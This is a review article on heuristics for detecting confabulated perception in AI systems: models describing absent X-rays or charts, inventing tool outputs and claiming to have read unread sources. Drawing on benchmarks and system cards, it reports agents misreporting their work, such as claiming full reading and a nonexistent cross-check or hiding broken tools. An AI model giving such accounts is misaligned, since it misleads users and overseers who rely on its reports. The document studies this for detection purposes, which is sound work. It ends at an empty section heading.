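# Heuristics for Detecting Confabulated Perception in AI Systems

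## What a fabricated observation is and what a detector can see

A fabricated observation, or confabulated perception, is an AI system's claim to have seen, read, heard or measured something it never received as input. For example, a chatbot might describe a photograph that failed to upload, a research assistant might quote a web page it did not open, or a software agent might give an account balance although the database returned an error. Such reports usually read like any other answer, so users have little reason to check them.

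Early chatbots worked from typed text alone, so the user could see all of the model's input. Current systems also accept images, documents and recordings, and many act as agents that call tools such as a search engine or a database and write their answers from the results. An input can go missing at any step. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) lists an image that fails to upload, one that a programming interface omits and one that a larger chain of agents drops. It warns that in each case the model may invent a plausible picture and carry on.

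A detector is any procedure that flags suspect reports. The detectors that need the least computation work on the finished answer. They use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to check how much evidence the claims rest on, whether that evidence supports them, and whether the stated confidence fits it.

### The main forms

The clearest case of a fabricated observation is a description of an image that was never provided. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one. The model returned a report in the format radiologists use, with findings followed by an impression, and described clear lungs and a normal heart outline. When asked for the licence plate number in a nonexistent photograph, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Asadi and colleagues call the invented image a mirage.

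Later work extended the word to images that arrive but are useless for the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with an all-black image, a genuine image of the same kind that is not the one asked about, and an image from another field. The same-kind swap is the dangerous one because it happens when a hospital misroutes a scan, and the chest X-ray that arrives looks as it should but belongs to another patient.

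The wrong image also makes the definition slightly less clear, because a model that accurately describes the stranger's X-ray has observed something, just not what the user thinks. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count an answer as a mirage if it asserts the absent subject, but not if it describes what the unrelated picture really shows. People find this distinction hard to apply, and the study's two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 same-kind swaps, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

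Models also fabricate observations of files and tool results. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which an attachment is missing, a page will not load or a program crashes, and the model can see the failure. It scores two faults separately. "False success" is an unsupported claim that an action or a check went through, such as reporting that tests passed after the test program crashed. "Fabricated detail" is concrete content, such as a value, a quotation or a count, that depends on evidence the model did not receive.

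A tool can fail without returning an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for an account balance to which the tool replies with the status "ok" and the characters #Zx!! in place of the number. An honest report is that the service returned an unreadable value. A fabrication is an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or the string #Zx!! presented as the balance. The paper places the hedged answer, which gives the garbled value with a warning that it may be corrupted, between the two.

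A hedged answer can also be a fabricated observation. Asadi and colleagues count an answer as a mirage only if it expresses no uncertainty, and *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) has its automated judge apply nearly the same test for unrelated, blank and noise images. Under that rule, a model that never received a film could write "there seems to be a small effusion, though I cannot be certain", and the answer would not count as a mirage. The hedge makes the report less confident, but the model still has no film to base it on.

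In the last form, the unread source, an agent claims to have read material it never saw. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that claimed in its research report to have coded two historical texts "in full", although the pages it fetched were cut off. The agent also reported a cross-check against a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other, but nothing in the code it ran corresponds to such a catalogue. An automated grader gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the code.

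A citation to an unread source is easy to confuse with a bad citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations to sources that do not exist from citations to sources that do not support the claim. A citation that has neither fault can still refer to a page the model never opened, if the model reproduced the citation from its training data.

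### Misreading an input and inventing one

Every image model also makes ordinary mistakes about images it does have. Asadi and colleagues distinguish these from mirages by the "epistemic frame", which is roughly the shared assumption about what evidence is available. They use "hallucination" for ungrounded details added within a valid frame, as when a model is given a photograph and describes a dog that isn't in it. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because there is no photograph, and everything the model then writes depends on the assumption that there is one.

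Misread images and fabricated observations need different remedies. If a model mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule, a better model or a second reader may correct it, and the rest of its report may be sound. If no X-ray arrived, a second reader has nothing to look at, and every finding in the report is worthless, including reassuring ones such as "heart size normal". The remedy is to send the file again.

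Partial data falls between the two. In an experiment from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a table, with no error message, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000. The true figure was $48,750. The agent correctly summed the rows it had, but it had not observed whether they were all the rows. The paper grades the whole answer as fabricated because it asserts a wrong total, but it seems more exact to call the sum a real observation and the words "all rows" a fabricated one.

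That is a reason to judge claims rather than whole answers. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence can contain more than one. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that dates both the Transformer architecture and the release of ChatGPT.

### Where "confabulation" comes from

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology. StatPearls, an online medical reference, defines it as producing a false memory without intent to deceive, hence the nickname "honest lying". The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the symptom in patients with amnesia in 1889, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished fantastic, unprompted stories from what he called confabulation of embarrassment, in which a patient covers a gap in memory.

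Most clinical confabulation concerns memory, but the closest parallel to a mirage is Anton syndrome, in which damage to the visual parts of the brain leaves people blind and unaware of it. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who knew which hospital he was in and what month it was, and told his doctors he could see. When they held up scissors, he reported a white coat. Another time, he misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had named it correctly.

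The parallel has limits. The patient had a brain injury, whereas a model with a failed upload may be able to process images normally but have received none. We can establish that no image reached the model without settling whether it believes anything. AI researchers also use "confabulation" in other senses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for any confident wrong answer and "confabulation" only for one that no rewording of the question corrects. Neither definition covers a correct description of an image that nobody sent.

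### Truth and perception come apart

Such correct descriptions exist, and philosophers of memory had described the equivalent case before image models made it a practical concern. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, objects to definitions that require confabulations to be false. He cites experiments in which psychologists lead people to "remember" being lost in a shopping mall as children. Suppose one subject really had been lost in a mall but had retained nothing of it. The suggested memory would be true, but the subject would still be confabulating, because the memory was produced by the same process as the other subjects' false ones.

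Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that an apparent memory is confabulated when it does not depend in the proper way on the earlier experience, even if it is true. Michaelian instead asks whether the process that produced the memory is reliable. Bernecker's criterion seems to fit AI systems better. A model can be quite reliable about chest X-rays without seeing any, because most questions contain clues to the answer and some findings are far more common than others. But a user who asks what a particular film shows wants an answer that would change if the film were different.

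Truth and observation therefore vary independently, and for a report on an X-ray that gives four cases.

| | The film reached the model | No film reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true of the patient | Correct reading | Fabricated observation that happens to be right |
| The report is false of the patient | Misreading | Fabricated observation that is also wrong |

Fact-checking tests whether a claim is true, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, while perception-checking tests whether the model had any input to read. A fact-checker therefore misses a fabrication that happens to be correct, and a perception-checker doesn't flag an honest misreading of real input. Zhu and colleagues score perception by whether the evidence shown to the model warrants the claim, not just whether the claim matches a known answer.

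Even in the left-hand column, a model can receive an image and still answer from the wording of the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output does not show this directly. It uses a form of input-removal test, asking each question with and without the image and comparing the two responses.

The same limit applies to a detector that reads only the text of an answer. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a radiologist in a similar position. A patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend who was being admitted, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing, because the story was coherent and he did not know how MG had come to be there. Access to a log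 of what reached the model would settle the case of the missing image, but not the case of the misrouted scan, where the log would show that the model received a chest X-ray.

### The X-ray that did not upload

The running example is an invented case. A user writes, "Here is my chest X-ray. What does it show?" The upload fails, and the model receives only the text. It reports four findings: a patch of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) in the right lower lobe, a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the same side, a heart of normal size, and no pneumothorax (collapsed lung). It then states, without qualification, that the user has bacterial pneumonia and cites a published guideline on treating pneumonia in adults. The guideline is real and cited accurately, but it contains nothing about this patient.

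Evidence density is the amount of evidence relative to what the answer claims, which here is one reference for five claims about the user's chest. The check for support compares the guideline with each of those claims, and the guideline establishes none of them. Confidence misalignment is the gap between an answer's confidence and its evidence. Here the answer states the diagnosis without qualification and has no evidence for it.

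The second check depends on entailment. Evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true. Evidence can be on the same topic as a claim without entailing it. For example, a guideline on treating pneumonia does not entail that this user has pneumonia.

Support in this sense depends on the evidence at hand. Raimondi and colleagues sort claims by whether the available evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them unverifiable, and they point out that a claim may be true but unsupported by the passages supplied. For example, the user may have pneumonia even though nothing in the conversation supports that claim.

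### How to read a detector's scores

Suppose a clinic's assistant gives 100 answers about X-rays, and in 10 of them the film never arrived and the model made up the findings. The base rate of fabrication is then 10%. A detector goes through all 100 with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

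Recall is the share of fabricated answers that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are fabricated, here 8 of 17, or 47%. A doctor who follows up every flag will find that more than half are false alarms, even though the detector catches most fabrications and wrongly flags few sound answers. Precision falls further as fabrications become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

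A false positive is an error by the detector, whereas false abstention is an error by the model, which declines to answer even though it received a valid film. Training a model to decline more often can reduce fabrication but increase false abstention, and a test that counts only fabrications will miss that increase.

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the user picks the score above which to raise a flag. AUC (area under the curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing that cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two fabricated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fabricated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because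 AUC compares answers in such pairs, it does not depend on the base rate of fabrication, and a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare.

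## How often models report what they did not perceive, and why

The base rate of fabrication in a system's traffic depends on how often an input goes missing and how often the model invents one when that happens. If one upload in 200 fails and the model makes up an image in 60% of those cases, 0.3% of all answers contain a fabricated observation. Most published tests measure only how often models invent a missing input. Researchers remove the input, ask the question anyway and count the answers written as if nothing were missing. A 60% rate in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic, where most inputs arrive.

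### Questions about absent images

Asadi and colleagues built a set of 200 questions, called Phantom-0, to measure how often models describe images they never received. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, which range from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. The researchers sent the questions without further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" where a question could also make sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in.

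The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest available in late 2025. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Newer versions were not reliably better, and some did this more often than their predecessors.

The rate rose further when the researchers also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction that developers often use in evaluations. Most models then described absent images 90% to 100% of the time.

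Asadi and colleagues ran their main tests through the programming interfaces that developers use, and noticed that the same companies' consumer chat apps acknowledged a missing image more often. They suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. But when they added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt, the apps did about as badly as the programming interfaces. The line imitates information that some software sends with an image, and in a real failure that information could arrive without the file.

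These rates depend on how the researchers scored the answers. GPT-5, one of the models under test, checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and every answer that did neither counted as a mirage. This method misses answers that invent image details but express uncertainty. It can also overcount, because if a model worked out the moon's phase from the calendar, without describing any picture, its answer would count as a mirage.

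### What the invented images show

The invented details are specific and differ between models. When Asadi and colleagues asked which tissue a nonexistent microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. It also read a nonexistent newspaper as Spanish at one setting and as Chinese at another, and quoted invented text both times.

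To see whether the invented findings were skewed in a particular direction, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They made each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the element of chance in the model's choice of words. "Normal" and "no diagnosis found" were among the most common results. The second category pools refusals, empty responses and answers in which the model noted that the image was missing. Taken together, however, diseases clearly outnumbered both. Some of the most frequent were serious: melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

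This experiment is better evidence of what a mirage contains than of how often one occurs, because every request falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which invites the model to give a diagnosis. The experiment also tested only one model. GPT-5's invented report of a normal chest X-ray shows that a mirage can also be falsely reassuring.

### Right answers without the image

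Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, with and without their images or videos. Three were medical and three general. For each of four models they calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (44%) correctly without images. With images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score was about 71%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

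Part of each mirage score comes from lucky guesses. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so guessing at random would get about half of them right. If a model scored 80% with images, random guessing without them would give it a mirage score of 62.5% (50/80).

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the improvement from adding images. Their own counts do not fully support this. In the run they used to clean the benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions, or 32%, without images. With images it scored 68.8%, a gain of almost 37 points, though the 32% and 68.8% may come from separate runs. The broader finding, that these models answer many visual questions from the text alone, does not depend on this claim.

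The cleaning procedure removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Models can guess correctly by chance, so a removed question was not necessarily answerable from its text. MicroVQA offers five options per question, so if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and those questions would be removed.

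The surviving questions were, by construction, ones the model had answered wrongly from the text alone. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This suggests that it often repeated its wrong answer even when it had the image.

In the most extreme case, a text-only model outscored all the leading image models on the held-out test questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. It also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues had trained the small language model, Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers with the images removed. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

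The small model had learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answer options were written, not how to diagnose patients, and radiologists had no such training. The model also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones, and sometimes indistinguishable from them. An explanation that uses the right vocabulary and gives findings that fit the conclusion is therefore poor evidence that a model looked at anything.

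When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the warning than without it in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in five, and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, and that when it answers as if an image were present, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the experiment covers one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than one respect. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find the questions that do not need an image. The result suggests that they will miss some, and this practical conclusion is more secure than the inference about two modes.

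### Missing charts and broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document published with that model, reports similar tests of the company's own models. One used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. The earlier reasoning model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. In a second test, where the models needed to browse the web but the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% and 11%.

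OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this kind of situation by disabling tools or making them return error codes, removing important content from users' requests, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The low rates therefore show that the training worked on problems much like those it used, but they are weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of failure, such as the misrouted scan.

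The improvement on missing images did not last. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, December 2025) compared the "thinking" versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This time OpenAI split the chart questions by how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format. The rate rose from 34.1% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2 when the requirements were lenient, and from 34.3% to 88.8% when they were strict, such as an instruction to output only an integer. The broken-browser rate was about 9% for both models.

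OpenAI attributes part of the rise to conflicting instructions, since a model told to output only an integer cannot report a missing chart without disobeying. This cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-5.1 did equally well under both kinds of prompt and GPT-5.2 did worse even under the lenient one. Strict prompts also make confabulation harder to detect, because an answer of just "7" contains no description to check, no source to count and no expression of confidence to compare with the evidence.

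OpenAI's later documents continue the broken-tool tests. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6%. The only other test in the card's section on deceiving users covers coding tasks. The lack of a missing-chart test is notable because GPT-5.2 had regressed on that test.

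Progress was also uneven across the GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times that of GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Luna's was only about three times that of GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the broken-search test again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that both models in the next release were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

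Anthropic also tests for invented inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate evaluations of factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations". Input hallucinations are errors about what the model was given, for example when context is missing or a tool is unavailable. The summary reports that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

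### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The tests remove different things and define failure differently, so comparing these figures does not show which model is most honest.

| Test | What is missing | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom-0 | Any image | No mention of a missing image and no sign of uncertainty | Over 60% on average |
| Charts, August 2025 | The chart | A response classified as deceptive | o3 87%, gpt-5-thinking 9% |
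| Charts, December 2025 | The chart | Any attempt at an answer | GPT-5.1 34%, GPT-5.2 54% or 89% |
| Browsing, August 2025 | Working browsing tools | A response classified as deceptive | o3 61%, gpt-5-thinking 11% |
| Search, September 2026 | The search tool | No acknowledgement that search was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8%, GPT-6 Astra 1.6% |

GPT-5 was one of the models that averaged over 60% on Phantom-0, yet its thinking version scored 9% on OpenAI's missing charts. The two tests used different questions and scoring rules. OpenAI had also trained the model on missing inputs, and Asadi and colleagues tested some models with little or no reasoning. Any of these factors could account for much of the gap, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

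The broken-search test differs more fundamentally from the others because a model can fail it without fabricating anything. If a user asks for the capital of Australia while the search tool is down, a model that answers "Canberra" from memory without mentioning the tool fails the test. The 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a rate of undisclosed tool failures, and an unknown share of them involved invented search results.

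Comparisons are safest within one test, run at one time under one set of rules, as with o3 and gpt-5-thinking in August 2025. Even then, the result applies to the particular versions tested, and OpenAI has since gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so the rates listed there are better evidence that the problem exists, and that training can change it, than a guide to any current product. All these tests also select for situations that provoke the failure, and OpenAI found much lower rates of deception when it monitored ordinary traffic.

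### Why training permits it

Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to answer from the text because this is often the most direct way to get the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues turn this idea into a two-step mathematical argument about training.

During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer. Its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and about 3.3 bits if it gave 1/10. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

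Call the image V, the question Q and the answer A. A model that makes full use of the image can bring its average penalty down to H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. In both cases the model reaches its minimum by giving each answer its true probability, given the information it uses. Proposition 1 states that the difference between the two minimums is

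I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

This quantity, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reduces our uncertainty about the answer once we know the question. If the question almost determines the answer, the quantity is small, and a model that ignores the image does nearly as well in training as one that uses it.

Suppose a training set contains 100 chest X-rays, each with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" The correct answer is "no" for 90 of them, and the film always settles the matter. A model that reads the films perfectly pays nothing. A model that ignores them does best by giving "no" a probability of 90% every time. It then pays 0.152 bits on each of the 90 healthy films and 3.32 bits on each of the other ten:

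90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32 = 46.9 bits, or about 0.47 bits per question

So the image provides 0.47 bits of information per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. If the answer were "no" 99% of the time, the image would provide 0.08 bits. The model that ignores the films answers correctly for 90 patients in 100, which looks like a respectable benchmark score, but it misses every collapsed lung.

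Proposition 1 does not prove that trained models ignore their images, because a model that trains for long enough should still find the saving of 0.47 bits. Ahmed and colleagues conjecture that a model may miss it because the language part starts out already trained, so it quickly learns whatever the text can predict and leaves little error for the image part to learn from.

The argument's premise also holds better in some domains than in others. Ahmed and colleagues put questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames, to five commercial models. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions, which again includes lucky guesses. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. Where the gain is 77 points, training would heavily penalize a model for ignoring the image.

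Proposition 2 comes closer to explaining the mirage itself, and it applies even to a model that reads every film perfectly. The loss is an average over training examples, and in standard training data each example comes with the image its question is about. The loss therefore does not depend on what the model does when the image is absent or wrong. A model that asks for the file and a model that invents a film could have the same training loss.

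Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p(a | q, v) is the probability that the model would give answer a if it saw image v, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of that image given the question, as estimated from the training data. If one kind of image is far more likely than the rest, the result is close to the answer the model would give about that image. In the pneumothorax example, the most likely film shows two normal lungs, so the model answers "no", perhaps adding that both lungs are fully expanded. This answer happens to be right for 90% of the patients whose uploads failed.

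This seems to conflict with Gemini-3-Pro's tendency to diagnose serious disease, but Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so when training data associate an image with an open request for a diagnosis, the image is more likely to be abnormal than one taken in a clinic. The same model could therefore deny a pneumothorax when asked about one but still diagnose pneumonia when asked what an X-ray shows. This explanation would predict the invented consolidation and effusion in the running example.

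The proposition assumes the averaging and does not show that models work this way. Gemini-3-Pro's 200 runs produced a range of diagnoses for each kind of image, which fits a weighted mixture better than a single most likely picture. The argument also does not establish whether the model forms anything like an internal image or simply follows the wording. *Mirage Probes* treats these as separate kinds of mirage.

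The claim that training leaves a gap has better support, because training models to recognize missing or unusable inputs seems to help. Ahmed and colleagues sharply reduced mirages by training models to decline to answer when an image was blank or wrong. OpenAI's missing-chart rate fell from 87% to 9% after it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that an input was missing, although that model also differs from the earlier one in other ways. The rise with GPT-5.2 suggests that other goals, such as obeying an instruction to reply with a single number, can override such training.

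## Evidence density: counting what stands behind the claims

The evidence density heuristic treats claims with few supporting sources as suspect. A program can count the sources in a finished answer, but it cannot tell from that answer alone whether the AI system received the X-ray it describes. The heuristic is reasonable for encyclopedia articles but suits reports of observations much less well, because the best evidence for what an X-ray shows is the X-ray itself, which does not appear in a reference list.

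### From an answer to a number

To compute evidence density, a program splits an answer into claims, attaches any available evidence to each claim and counts the evidence. It then normalises the count, usually by dividing it by the number of claims, so that long and short answers can be compared. It flags answers whose density falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, or one source for every two claims, the program flags an answer with eight claims and two sources because its density is 2/8, or 0.25.

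Evidence density depends on how the program splits the text into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares several splitters on two sentences, which state that France is in Europe and that its 2026 population, excluding the overseas departments, is 64.5 million. RefChecker, which breaks text into subject-relation-object triples, finds four claims. VeriScore, which keeps dates and other conditions attached to the statement they qualify, finds two. If the passage had one reference, its density would be 0.25 with RefChecker and 0.5 with VeriScore, so a rule that flags densities below 0.5 would flag it only with RefChecker. A threshold is therefore valid only for the splitter the developers used to set it.

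Splitters can also count the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues' own system may split a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians into two facts, each of which repeats that he played for the club, so three pieces of information are counted as four. Removing the duplicates brought the system's scores closer to human ones.

Developers must also choose where the evidence comes from. They can count the references in the answer, or have the program search for pages that match each claim. A search can find good sources that the model never opened. If an agent falsely reports that it checked a quotation but gets the facts right from memory, the search will supply the evidence the agent lacked, and the evidence density will be high.

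### Four quantities with one name

"Density" can refer to four quantities. Sources per claim is the number of references divided by the number of claims. The share of claims with a source is the fraction that have at least one reference. The share of claims verified is the fraction for which a checker has confirmed that a source supports the claim. Perceptual detail is the number of specifics in the answer, such as sizes, places and colours. It is not evidence in the ordinary sense, but readers may take it as a sign that someone looked.

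The invented X-ray report makes five claims about the user's chest and cites one guideline for the diagnosis. The table compares it with two variants. In one, the model cites four more guidelines for the diagnosis. In the other, the model receives a real X-ray and makes the same five claims after reading it, without citing anything.

| | Invented, one guideline | Invented, five guidelines | Genuine reading, no references |
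|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per claim | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Share of claims with a source | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of claims verified from the references | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Details of place or size | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The extra guidelines multiply the number of sources per claim by five and change nothing else. The genuine reading does not come out ahead on any of the four measures, and on two of them it ranks below both inventions. Counting the film as a source would correct this, but the program would then need a record that the film arrived, and the text does not contain one.

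The share of claims verified has the longest history as a research tool. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split the biographies into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is simple:

score = supported statements ÷ all statements

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, and other researchers later built their own. Liu and colleagues compared three recent systems on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the human scores. Programs can therefore compute this quantity well when a good reference text exists, such as Wikipedia for public figures, but no such text describes a private person's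 lungs.

Min and colleagues also found that whether a PerplexityAI sentence had a citation was almost unrelated to whether it was supported, with citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones. Search systems have changed greatly since 2023, so these percentages may not apply to current systems, but they show why the share of claims with a source cannot be used to measure the share verified.

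A known weakness of the FActScore formula is that a model can raise its score by saying less. Some later systems, beginning with SAFE, set a target number of facts, K, and also measure recall, the share of that target the answer reaches. If K is 10, an answer with two claims, both verified, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.33. This removes the advantage of brevity, but it also lowers the score of a complete answer that needs only two facts.

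### How Provenance Density works

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, combine the number of sources, their reputation and their relevance in one score, which they call Provenance Density. They intended the score to be costly to fake. For a text T it is

D(T) = (1 − P_int) × tanh[ (1/β) × Σ_c ( Σ_s w(s,c) )^λ ]

The calculation starts with the inner sum. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the text into claims, and the program discards any claim shorter than five tokens (roughly, words). It runs one web search for each remaining claim c and keeps the top three results. Each result s receives a weight:

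w(s,c) = reputation × (match ratio)³

Reputation is 1 for government and university sites, Wikipedia, and major news and science outlets. It is 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, Quora and Medium, and 0.5 for everything else. The match ratio is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords that appear in the search result's snippet. If a claim has four such keywords and the snippet contains two, the ratio is 0.5 and its cube is 0.125, so a half-matching page counts for very little.

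The program adds up the weights for each claim and raises the sum to the power λ, which is 1.2. Because λ is greater than 1, three sources for one claim count for more than one source for each of three claims (3.74 against 3.00). It then adds the results for all claims, divides by β, which is 5, and applies the function tanh, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, to get a score between 0 and 1.

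The factor in front, 1 − P_int, is the consistency term. The generating model answers the same question five times, which gives ten pairs of answers, and a second model checks each pair for contradictions. The term is the share of pairs with no contradiction. If four answers agree and the fifth contradicts them all, four of the ten pairs conflict and the term is 0.6. Agreement between samples measures confidence, not evidence, so a model that repeats the same falsehood five times gets the full 1.

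Some worked cases, all with the consistency term at 1, show how the evidence part behaves.

| Answer | Sum over claims | D(T) |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, three sources of weight 1 | 3.74 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus nine claims with no source | 3.74 | 0.63 |
| Ten claims, one source of weight 0.5 each | 4.35 | 0.70 |
| Twenty claims, one source of weight 0.5 each | 8.71 | 0.94 |

Zhang and colleagues treat scores of 0.7 and above as high trust. The ten thinly sourced claims reach that threshold, although each has a sixth as much evidence as the single claim in the first row, because the formula sums over claims without dividing by their number. Adding weakly sourced claims raises the score, and adding unsourced claims does not lower it. The score therefore measures the amount of evidence rather than its density, despite its name. A one-claim answer can never reach 0.7, because the program keeps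 only three results per claim.

The formula also doesn't check whether a page agrees with the claim. For example, the only keyword in the claim "Napoleon was an unusually short man" is "Napoleon", so a page explaining that he was of average height matches perfectly and counts as full support.

The same gap affects the X-ray report. If the model writes "The chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe", the only capitalised keyword is "X-ray", so any page whose snippet mentions X-rays matches. Three hits from government or university sites would give this invented finding the maximum weight, and two such findings would bring D(T) to 0.90. If the model writes "There is consolidation in the right lower lobe", there is no keyword, and the published formula gives the finding a weight of zero. The score depends on the phrasing, not on whether the model received an X-ray. Zhang and colleagues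 list "empty-keyword exploitation" among the weaknesses they found, which suggests that their program may give such claims more weight than the published formula does.

### The audit of 200 answers

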